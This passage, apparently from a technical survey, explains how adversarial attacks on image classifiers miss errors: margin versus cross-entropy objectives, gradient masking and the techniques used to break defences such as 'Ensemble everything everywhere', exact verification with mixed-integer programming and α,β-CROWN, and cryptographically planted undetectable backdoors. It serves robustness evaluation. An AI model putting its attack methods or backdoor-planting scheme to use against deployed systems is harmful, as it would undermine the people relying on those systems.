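∇l = the sum of pⱼ ∇(zⱼ − z_y) over all wrong labels j

where pⱼ is the probability of label j. Each wrong label pulls the input towards its own boundary, in proportion to its probability. Here the two boundaries are 0.707 away in perpendicular directions, and the search passes between them, just as expected-loss PGD passed between the two members in the 45° example.

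### Why a perfect maximizer of the margin cannot miss

A different objective removes this problem. Let the margin be the highest wrong score minus the correct score:

M(δ) = max over j ≠ y of zⱼ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)

Ties aside, the network misclassifies the input exactly when M is positive, so the attacker wants M to be large. The margin y f(x) of a two-label classifier has the opposite sign.

Suppose that δ* maximizes the margin M over the admissible set, and that some admissible perturbation δ′ causes an error. Then M(δ*) ≥ M(δ′) > 0, so δ* causes an error too. An attack that always returns a maximizer of the margin is therefore consistent, for any network and any number of labels (Proposition 1 of Robey and colleagues). In their linear example, the margin is −0.2 at (0, 0.8) and 0.131 at (0.566, 0.566), so the attacker chooses the second perturbation, which causes an error.

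The proof uses only the fact that zero separates the margins of misclassified inputs from those of correctly classified ones, so it would work for any objective with such a threshold. With two labels, cross-entropy equals log(1 + e^M), which increases with M, so its threshold is log 2.

The proposition assumes perfect maximization, which is NP-hard for networks, so the margin takes away one cause of misses and leaves the other.

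Some designers have used objectives whose flaw is less obvious than that of cross-entropy. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied has a separate detector for each label. It predicts the label whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the input if that score is too low. The designers' attack maximized the highest score among the wrong labels' detectors. But this score can rise without causing an error if the correct label's score rises with it. For each wrong label, Tramèr and colleagues first raised its score relative to all the others, then raised it further until the defence accepted the input. With the defence set to reject 5% of clean inputs, this attack reduced its robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

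An inconsistent objective may still work well in practice. Another of the thirteen defences takes a majority vote among three networks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' probabilities, although they knew this was the wrong objective because two wrong votes are enough to fool the defence. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% with a budget of 0.031, while the designers had reported 13.5% with a budget of 0.1.

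### Different objectives for attack and training

Robey and colleagues apply the same reasoning to adversarial training. The defender usually minimizes the same cross-entropy that the attacker maximizes, which makes training a zero-sum game. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so the defender can reduce the error by minimizing it. But raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the error, so cross-entropy is a poor objective for the attacker. They therefore have the attacker maximize the margin while the defender minimizes cross-entropy on the resulting inputs, and the game is no longer zero-sum.

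In their experiments on CIFAR-10, this change prevented most of the decline in robust accuracy late in training but did not raise its peak. A ResNet-18 trained against ten-step PGD had 46.7% accuracy under that attack at its best point in training and 39.9% at the end. For a network trained against the margin-based attack, the corresponding figures were 45.7% and 45.4%. At their best points, the two networks were almost equally robust to Auto-PGD, with accuracies of 44.4% and 44.3%.

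### Attacking one wrong label at a time

The margin can be hard to maximize even for a linear classifier. It is the maximum of several linear functions, one for each wrong label, and can have several local maxima on the boundary of the perturbation budget. At each step, PGD targets only the wrong label that currently scores highest, which may be a label that no admissible perturbation can make the classifier predict.

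*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) illustrates this with three labels and two input entries. At the clean input, label 2 trails the correct label by 0.547 and label 3 trails by 0.593. But the boundary with label 2 is 0.72 away and the boundary with label 3 is only 0.50 away, because label 3's score catches up faster. The paper states a budget of 0.4, which reaches neither boundary, so the example needs a larger budget, such as 0.6. With that budget, PGD on the margin moves toward label 2 and gets stuck 0.12 short of the boundary. PGD on cross-entropy follows a mixture of both directions and reaches label 3. Cross-entropy is the wrong objective, but it works better here because it is easier to maximize from the clean input.

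In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) use a separate run for each wrong label. Their MultiTargeted attack maximizes zⱼ − z_y for one label j at a time and keeps any error it finds. For a linear classifier, each of these objectives is linear, so every local maximum over a convex admissible set is a global maximum. The largest of the K − 1 maxima is the highest margin. Given enough steps in each run, the attack is therefore consistent for linear classifiers with any number of labels, and for networks that are linear throughout the budget.

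To measure how often ordinary PGD fails in this way, Gowal and colleagues drew a million random linear classifiers with three labels. When a perturbation could cause an error, PGD with two random starts found such a perturbation 96.2% of the time. The rate fell to 92.4% when perturbations could produce only one of the two wrong labels. MultiTargeted always succeeded. PGD did worse when perturbations could produce a smaller share of the wrong labels, so it is more likely to miss errors on good classifiers, for which that share is small.

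There is no such guarantee for networks that are not linear within the budget, and the results are mixed. Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of gradient computations. On the CIFAR-10 network from the public challenge by Mądry's group, accuracy was 44.51% under tuned PGD and 44.05% under MultiTargeted. On the group's MNIST network, PGD was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network was much less linear around the test images, so extra starting points mattered more than the choice of loss. On ImageNet, a network with added denoising layers looked more robust than the plain version under ordinary PGD, but the two were level under MultiTargeted.

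Robey and colleagues later proposed much the same attack under the name BETA and compared it with AutoAttack, the suite of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard. On nine of the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 networks, BETA with 30 steps and one start differed from AutoAttack by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points and ran about five times faster. Because two quite different procedures found nearly the same number of errors, the comparison also gives some reassurance about AutoAttack, at least for adversarially trained networks of the usual kind. Both attacks could still be missing the same errors.

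The choice between cross-entropy and the margin matters more in a single short run. Antoniou and colleagues attacked 25 robust networks with 100 steps of PGD from the clean input. Accuracy was lower with the margin on 22 networks, lower with cross-entropy on two and equal on one. The largest difference was 6.3 points. They then used cross-entropy for the first half of the run and the margin for the second half. This lowered accuracy on all 25 networks, by 0.4 to 2.6 points compared with whichever single loss had given the lower accuracy. A perfect maximizer of the margin would have found every error that the combined attack found, so PGD on the margin missed errors on all 25 networks because it did not fully maximize the margin.

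### Gradients that vanish or mislead

Some networks are much harder to search than these because their gradients do not lead the search towards errors that exist, an effect researchers call gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences accepted at one conference that year and found that seven relied on this effect. They defeated six completely and one partially. One of the other two defences was adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it, and the 2018 attacks did not contradict its reported robustness.

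A gradient can vanish because a network is very confident. The gradient of cross-entropy weights each wrong label's contribution by that label's probability. If the wrong labels' scores are 200 below the top score, their probabilities are about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD has nothing to normalize. The designers of a defence can cause this unintentionally, because multiplying all the scores by a large constant widens the gaps between them without changing any prediction.

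Tramèr and colleagues found score gaps of about 200 in a network that predicts the label whose fixed centre is nearest to the input's features. Dividing the scores by a constant before attacking lowered the network's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. They then replaced cross-entropy with an attack that moved the features towards each wrong label's centre in turn, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

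A small gradient can also stall an attack that does not normalize it. In another of the thirteen evaluations, the designers' version of PGD left out the sign function. When the network was confident, the gradient of cross-entropy was often 10⁻⁵ or smaller, so the steps were tiny. With a budget of 0.1, this attack succeeded on 8.5% of images when the loss was cross-entropy and on more than 32% when it was the margin, whose gradient varies much less in size.

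Repeated computation can have the same effect. Some defences clean an image with an optimization loop before classifying it, and the gradient has to pass back through every round. If each round halves the gradient, 100 rounds shrink it by a factor of about 10³⁰, and if each round doubles it, it grows by the same factor. Athalye and colleagues change the variable so that the attack searches among images the loop would leave unchanged, and the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

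A gradient of normal size can also point in the wrong direction. One defence keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which outputs are kept, so the loss consists of small regions separated by jumps. The gradient gives the slope within the current region, which has little to do with how the loss changes across the allowed perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the gradient with an average slope over a wider area, estimated from 20,000 random perturbations. After 100 steps, the network's accuracy was 0%, while its designers had reported 13.1%. The accuracy of an adversarially trained version fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, well below what adversarial training achieves without this defence.

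### Steps that have no useful derivative

Many defences process the image before the network receives it. Suppose one rounds every pixel to one of eight levels. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and no gradient reaches the input. Larger changes still alter the rounded image, so the network may be as vulnerable as before.

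Athalye and colleagues overcame this with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, including the rounding, to get its true output, but replaces the troublesome step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Such preprocessing usually aims to return an image close to the original, so the identity function is often good enough. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. The attack worked far less well, or not at all, when they also used the smooth substitute in the forward pass.

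Numerical error can make a gradient useless even if every step is differentiable in theory. One ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues attacked passed its outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and, for the cross-entropy loss, another logarithm. When they removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and used a margin-type loss, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. It fell below 5% when they targeted each wrong label separately, with five starts per label, and kept any misclassified input found along the way.

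### Random preprocessing

If a defence adds random noise to its input, each gradient the attacker computes comes from a different random draw. Suppose that for one pixel, the noise in the gradient is normally distributed with a standard deviation ten times the true slope. The sign of a single gradient, which sets the direction of an ℓ∞ step, is then right only 54% of the time. Averaging 100 gradients at the same point reduces the noise by a factor of ten and raises this to 84%. Athalye and colleagues average gradients this way at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation. Even without averaging, a long run of PGD partly makes up for noisy gradients because a small majority of correct steps adds up.

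Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the apparent robustness of noise-based defences often comes mainly from this disturbance of the attacker's gradients. ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, fits that description. Its designers attacked it using PGD with several random starts but only one random draw per step. Tramèr and colleagues measured an accuracy of 35% when they repeated this attack, and 15% when they averaged 40 gradients per step. For an adversarially trained version, the figures were 50% and 32%.

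The averaging has to happen during the search. Another defence blends each input with randomly chosen images. Its designers ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which left accuracy at about 57%. But there is no particular reason to expect an average of failed perturbations to succeed. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the blended images at each step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

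### Too few steps

An attack may also stop too early. For a traditional ensemble trained to have diverse members, the designers ran ten steps of PGD, each a tenth of the budget long. Such a run can only just reach the edge of the budget, and only if every step goes the same way. It has no steps left for moving along the edge. The designers reported an accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues changed nothing about the objective at first and simply searched harder:

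| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reported by the designers | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A second attack that starts from a distant error | 5% |
| Several runs of the second attack | 0% |

The second attack starts from a misclassified image far outside the budget and moves along the decision boundary towards the clean image. It found errors that PGD missed, and running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference.

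### The attacks on "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A more recent defence combined several of these difficulties. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and no adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 accuracy was comparable with that of the top three models on RobustBench.

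The defence makes four copies of the image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarges them to the original size and stacks them as input to one network. It also adds random noise, a small random shift and slight changes of contrast and colour to each copy. The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the full network mistake a dog for a car, these layers still mostly represent a dog, so they trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the results.

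CrossMax, the rule for combining the layers' scores, borrows an idea from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts from each label's scores the highest that any layer gives it. These steps prevent any one layer or label from dominating. In the released code, each label's final score is the third-highest across the layers. Raising one layer's score may not help an attacker, because a different layer then supplies the third-highest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this "cat-and-mouse-like setup". But when the rule switches between layers, the gradient switches too, so the attack's search can miss an error that still exists.

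*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, in its corrected 2025 version, presents evidence of both random and masked gradients. (The first version had a bug that allowed perturbations that were too large, which Fort (2025) documented in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*.) The researchers plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice around an image, with one axis pointing towards a known error, and found a surface covered in tall spikes. When they fixed the random draws, most of the spikes disappeared, but a substantial dip remained that could trap a search. Averaging over many draws partly smoothed the surface.

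They trained the defence with its official code, since the larger models behind the 72% figure were not public. They then attacked 100 test images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, ran everything ten times because the defence is random, and added one improvement after another:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Further drop | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Further drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – | 64.1% | – |
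| AutoAttack | 61.8% | – | 47.9% | – |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 7.8 | 34.6% | 13.3 |
| Transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 21.4 | 22.2% | 12.4 |
| Averaged gradients | 27.5% | 5.1 | 19.5% | 2.7 |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3% | 16.2 | 13.8% | 5.7 |
| Best of this and an Auto-PGD attack | 10.9% | 0.4 | 13.6% | 0.2 |

Plain PGD already did better than AutoAttack. The researchers think this is because 500 steps gave the search more chances to average out the noise.

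The largest gain on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a copy of the defence in which the researchers had replaced CrossMax with an ordinary mean of the layers' scores. They searched for perturbations against this copy, then applied them to the real defence. Strictly speaking, this is the wrong objective, since the copy and the defence can disagree. But the copy has much better gradients, and most perturbations that fool it also fool the defence. The transferred perturbations gave a higher loss on the real defence than perturbations found by attacking it directly. If the robustness had come from CrossMax itself, the transfer would have failed.

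The last large drop, of 16.2 points, came when the researchers simultaneously increased the number of PGD steps, used up to 100 random draws per gradient, and replaced cross-entropy with a margin-type loss. It therefore cannot be divided between a better objective and a better search. The sizes of the other drops also depend on the order in which the researchers made the changes.

The second attack used Auto-PGD, again with transfer and averaged gradients, and lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 16.4%. Starting with three times the permitted budget and shrinking it to the limit during the run lowered accuracy to 15.3%, and using 1,000 steps lowered it to 13.8%. The attack used cross-entropy loss throughout, so the defence was already weak under that loss once the gradients were usable.

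With only 100 images, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points for an accuracy near 62% and about 3 points for one near 11%. This is too much uncertainty to rank attacks that differ by a point or two, but far too little to explain the 51-point difference between these accuracies. Since perturbations reduced accuracy from 88.9% to 10.9%, an attacker could remove at least 78 points. AutoAttack removed only 27, missing at least 65% of the possible damage, although it had agreed with BETA to within 0.17 points on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

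Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also pointed out that when they optimized an image against their defence, the changes often resembled the target label, as they do for adversarially trained networks. The later evaluation found some such perturbations, including a cat that took on features of a dog, but others resembled nothing in particular. Gradients that people can interpret therefore do not guarantee robustness. Fort maintains that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when attacks stay within the budget. Its accuracy of 10.9% is above zero, but this is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

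## Exact search, which cannot miss, and what it costs

A consistent attack could serve as a complete verifier, and the converse also holds. To use a complete verifier as an attack, the evaluator takes the perturbation that the verifier finds, or δ = 0 if it proves that none exists. Given enough time, this attack is consistent for every network that the verifier supports.

It is also consistent for randomized ensembles of such networks, unlike ARC, because the attacker can verify the members one at a time. Searching for the best attack on all members together is harder. Gross and colleagues encoded this search exactly for an attacker who may also randomize, but with a general-purpose logic solver the method scaled only to small examples.

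### Writing a network as linear constraints

Many image networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each computes a weighted sum z of earlier outputs and returns y = max(z, 0). The steps other than this max are mostly linear, so without it an attacker could find the worst perturbation with a linear program, an optimization problem that solvers handle quickly even with thousands of variables.

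Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replace each ReLU with linear inequalities and a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Suppose that z can range only from l to u within the budget, with l below zero and u above it. The constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The constraints therefore allow exactly the outputs the neuron can produce. An ℓ∞ budget and the valid pixel range add more linear constraints, while an ℓ2 budget needs a quadratic one. For each wrong label, the solver minimizes the correct label's lead over it, and a negative minimum means the network misclassifies some allowed input.

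A neuron needs no variable a if z cannot change sign within the budget. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0, and if l ≥ 0, it is always z. Tjeng and colleagues first estimate l and u by adding up the smallest and largest possible contributions from the previous layer, then run slower linear programs only for neurons where the sign of z is still undecided.

On an MNIST network with 4,804 neurons, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, an average of only 121 neurons stayed undecided, and the search took 3.5 seconds per image. A network with the same architecture but different training had 546 undecided neurons and took 136 seconds. The number of undecided neurons is therefore a better predictor of search time than the size of the network.

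### Branch and bound

With n undecided neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of "on" and "off". The network is linear within each combination, so a solver could run one linear program for each. Branch and bound usually avoids most of this work:

1. Let each a take any value from 0 to 1 and solve the resulting linear program. It allows everything the network can do and some things it can't, so its minimum is a lower bound on the lead.
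2. If the bound is positive, discard this part of the search, since it contains no errors.
3. If not, run the real network on the perturbation that gave the minimum. If the network errs, stop.
4. Otherwise, pick an undecided neuron, create one subproblem with z ≤ 0 and another with z ≥ 0, and repeat the procedure on both.

Every split fixes the state of one neuron, so the search must end. If it discards every subproblem without finding an error, the bounds together prove that the input is robust.

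Allowing fractional values of a replaces the neuron's upper limit with a straight line:

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For example, the one-neuron network that ARC failed on has a lead of 0.5 − 0.1δ − 10y, where y = max(0, z), z = −δ − 0.8, and the budget is 1. Since z ranges from −1.8 to 0.2, the line gives the bound y ≤ 0.1(1 − δ). The lead is then at least −0.5 + 0.9δ, which reaches its minimum of −1.4 at δ = −1. The real network has the same lead at that point, so a single linear program finds the error that ARC missed.

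A second neuron can make a split necessary. Let the lead be

0.5 − 0.1δ − 4·max(0, −δ − 0.6) + 8·max(0, −δ − 0.7)

again with a budget of 1:

| Part of the search | Lower bound on the lead | Reached at | Real lead there | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | −0.79 | δ = −0.7 | 0.17 | Split on the first neuron |
| First neuron off (δ ≥ −0.6) | 0.40 | δ = 1 | 0.40 | Discard |
| First neuron on (δ ≤ −0.6) | 0.17 | δ = −0.7 | 0.17 | Discard |

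The initial bound is too low because the linear program lets the first neuron output 0.34 at δ = −0.7, where its real output is 0.1. After the split, both bounds are exact and positive, which proves that the network makes no error within the budget.

### What PGD missed on the same networks

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine the exact robust accuracy of MNIST classifiers in the ℓ∞ norm. In the five cases below, the solver determined for every test image whether an adversarial example exists within the budget. "Certified" training minimizes an upper bound on the worst loss within the budget, and "adversarial" training uses PGD.

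| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Vulnerable images missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

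The last column is the miss rate m, for which other evaluations can give only a lower bound. PGD's misses raise the reported figure by almost 10 points with a budget of 0.4, but hardly affect it with a budget of 0.1, where few images are vulnerable. More restarts would probably reduce these misses, but they occurred even though the networks are small and have no defence designed to obstruct gradients.

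PGD was most likely to miss an image when its smallest adversarial perturbation was nearly as large as the budget. Tjeng and colleagues explain that PGD succeeds only if it starts in a region from which its steps lead to an error, and this region tends to be smaller for errors further from the clean image. They point out that a designer could make a network look robust under PGD by training it so that as many adversarial perturbations as possible lie just inside the budget.

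They also tested a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 neurons, allowing ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The solver hit its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images, so true robust accuracy was between 22.40% and 22.71%, compared with 23.48% under PGD. But certified training had reduced the network's clean accuracy to only 27%.

### Complete verifiers in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verifiers in which each task consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

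It still uses branch and bound, but it computes the bounds by enclosing each undecided neuron's output between two straight lines. It carries these lines through the layers to get a linear lower bound on the lead in terms of the input, which is easy to minimize over an ℓ∞ budget. The α in the name stands for adjustable slopes, which gradient steps tune to tighten the bound. The β stands for multipliers that build each split's conditions, z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, into the bound. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that this removes the need for a separate linear program at each split, so a graphics card can process thousands of subproblems at once.

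In the main track of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 tasks, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437. The main track of 2026 had 3,373 tasks. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using Anthropic's Claude. The 2026 tasks included:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Tasks | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
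| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes |

The number of parameters can mislead here too. Some of the VGG-16 tasks let the attacker change only one pixel, which leaves far fewer neurons undecided than a change to the whole image. The transformer tasks use an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. That benchmark also excludes images that PGD could break or a simple verifier could prove robust. The share of tasks solved in the competition therefore doesn't estimate the share of ordinary test images that a verifier could settle.

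Proofs that need branching are still slow. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), α,β-CROWN averaged 23 seconds per completed proof on CIFAR-100 and 26 seconds on TinyImageNet. A better rule for choosing which neuron to split gave average speed-ups of 16% and 21%, respectively.

α,β-CROWN runs PGD before it starts branching. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), which used networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, this first step found every counterexample that the verifier reported on four benchmarks. Branching contributed only proofs. PGD may have missed nothing on these networks, or the perturbations it missed may be among the tasks that ran out of time.

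### Timeouts and rounding errors

A verifier with a time limit is no longer a consistent attack. If it times out on an image, the evaluator cannot count that image as robust or vulnerable, so true robust accuracy is known only to lie between two bounds. On an MNIST classifier with just 500 neurons, Tjeng and colleagues' solver timed out on 16.45% of the images, so robust accuracy was somewhere between 69.19% and 85.64%. Setting most of the network's smallest weights to zero reduced timeouts to 3.2% and hardly affected clean accuracy.

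Under a time limit, exact search can find fewer errors than PGD. On the certified network with a budget of 0.1, PGD found errors on 4.11% of the images. Tjeng and colleagues' method found errors on 4.38% with a fast commercial solver, but on only 3.50% with GLPK, a slower, free solver.

Rounding can undermine even a completed verification. A proof usually treats a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, and the result can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0 because 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. If the top class's lead depends on such a sum, two machines that add the terms in different orders may make different predictions.

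In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used such errors to attack networks that Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, MIPVerify, had certified as robust. They recommend modelling the rounding in both the verifier and the deployed network, or using networks with whole-number arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the idealized network is the wrong thing to verify, since nobody deploys it.

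Counterexamples are easier to check than proofs, but the result of the check can depend on the computer. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that caused an error on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the 2025 competition twice, once exactly and once accepting counterexamples that missed the required output by up to 10⁻⁶. The additional counterexamples accepted under the second rule contradicted more proofs, which raised the number of wrong answers from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA. α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers under either rule.

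In 2026, a borderline counterexample still earned points but no longer counted as evidence against another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. The competition also includes SoundnessBench, a set of tasks whose designers planted counterexamples that PGD struggles to find. If a verifier reports a proof on any of these tasks, it probably has a bug.

### Why exact search can take so long

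Finding an adversarial perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-complete. It is in NP because a proposed perturbation is easy to check. In their 2017 paper on *Reluplex*, an early complete verifier, Katz and colleagues proved that it is also NP-hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) showed that verification remains hard even with one hidden layer and one output.

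A VNN-COMP benchmark called SAT ReLU suggests a short argument for this. It turns instances of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with up to three literals (variables or their negations). The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one literal true in every clause.

Give the network one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true. A literal has the value xᵢ, or 1 − xᵢ if it is negated. Now define a penalty P as the sum of

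- max(0, 1 − S) for each clause, where S is the sum of its literals' values, and
- max(0, xᵢ) − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1) for each variable, which is the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1.

P is 0 at any assignment that satisfies the formula. Conversely, if P is below 1 at some input, rounding every xᵢ to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that satisfies the formula. For each clause, the shortfall in S and the changes from rounding add up to at most P, so S is at least 1 − P after rounding. This is above 0, and S is now a whole number, so S is at least 1 and the clause is satisfied.

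Suppose the classifier's lead is P − ½, every entry of the clean input is ½, and the ℓ∞ budget is ½. With two or more variables, the network classifies the clean input correctly. If the formula can be satisfied, some perturbation within the budget lowers the lead to −½. Otherwise, no perturbation within the budget lowers it below ½. A polynomial-time consistent attack on networks with one hidden layer would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

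Some more precise estimates of the running time rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. For example, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies how hard it is to decide whether a network's output can be positive. With ℓ layers, d inputs and a description of N bits, known algorithms take about N^((ℓ−1)d) steps. Assuming the hypothesis, the paper shows that the exponent can't grow more slowly than (ℓ + d)².

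In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis, so this lower bound has lost its support. NP-completeness is unaffected, because the new algorithms for 3-SAT are still far from polynomial. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, their running time is

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

for n variables. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old lower bounds survive in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which remains plausible. Their general theorem doesn't directly cover a bound on the exponent of N, but it does apply to the 3-SAT network above, whose size grows in proportion to the formula. Under the older hypothesis, no complete verifier can handle all networks with n neurons in 2^O(n^(1−c)) time, for any constant c above 0, even if it may also take polynomial time in the size of the input.

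The new algorithms don't make verifiers faster in practice either. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type give no speedup on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

### Perturbations hidden with cryptography

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so the networks people use might all be easy to search. But a designer can use cryptography to deliberately build a network that is hard to search, and know where its errors are. Goldwasser and colleagues do this with digital signatures in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and others can check the signature with the matching public key but cannot feasibly forge one.

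Suppose a designer modifies a robust image classifier so that it changes its answer whenever some of the image's lowest-order bits contain a valid signature of the rest of the image. A 512-bit signature fits in the lowest bits of 512 of the 3,072 entries in a CIFAR-10 image. Writing it there changes each of those entries by at most 1/255, well within the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Anyone with the secret key can therefore make the classifier err on every image, so its true robust accuracy is zero.

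An attacker with full access to the weights can find the check and the public key. But on an image where the original classifier is robust, every adversarial perturbation contains a valid signature, so the attacker must forge a signature to find one of these perturbations. An efficient attack will almost always fail on such an image, and the evaluator will report at least the robust accuracy of the original classifier. ReLU neurons can implement logic gates, so the check can be part of the network. Therefore, if unforgeable signatures exist, no efficient attack is consistent for all networks. Unforgeable signatures exist if and only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but it gives a stronger result, because the designer can produce such networks at will.

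In this construction, anyone who inspects the network can see that it checks for something. Goldwasser and colleagues also build backdoors that an inspector cannot efficiently detect, even with the weights and training data. These backdoors work in certain models that learn from randomly generated features, and the designer plants them by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. For random Fourier features, they assume that continuous learning with errors is hard, which follows from standard lattice assumptions. For a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU features, they assume that sparse principal component analysis is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can detect a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of random data.

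A complete verifier would eventually find an adversarial perturbation even for the classifier with the signature check, but it would have to forge a signature to do so.

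## How to test whether an attack is missing perturbations

Complete verifiers are too slow for most large networks, so evaluators usually have to judge an attack by its results. One missed perturbation proves that an attack is inconsistent, but even many successes don't prove that it is consistent, because it could still fail on another input or network.

The hard part of this test is knowing that an adversarial perturbation exists where the attack found none. An evaluator can plant one in advance, deduce that one exists from the attack's results at other perturbation budgets, or find one with a different attack.

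| Test | What a failure proves | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plant perturbations in a modified network | The attack misses perturbations on the modified network | Whether real perturbations are harder to find than planted ones |
| Compare the attack's results at different budgets | The attack missed perturbations on the network itself | Whether it misses perturbations at every budget |
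| Compare with other attacks on the same inputs | The attack missed perturbations on the network itself | Whether all the attacks miss the same ones |

### Planting an adversarial perturbation

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a test that changes only the last layer of a network. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer computes the scores from these features with a linear function. For each test image, the evaluator takes five steps:

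1. Draw random points well inside the budget, and add the clean image to them.
2. Draw one or more random points at a distance of exactly ε from the clean image.
3. Compute the features of all these points and train a new last layer with two labels, one for the inner points and one for the boundary points. If the new layer cannot separate the two groups perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer's weights so that its scores cover the same range as the original network's, since very large or very small scores can make a weak attack fail.
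5. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the clean image.

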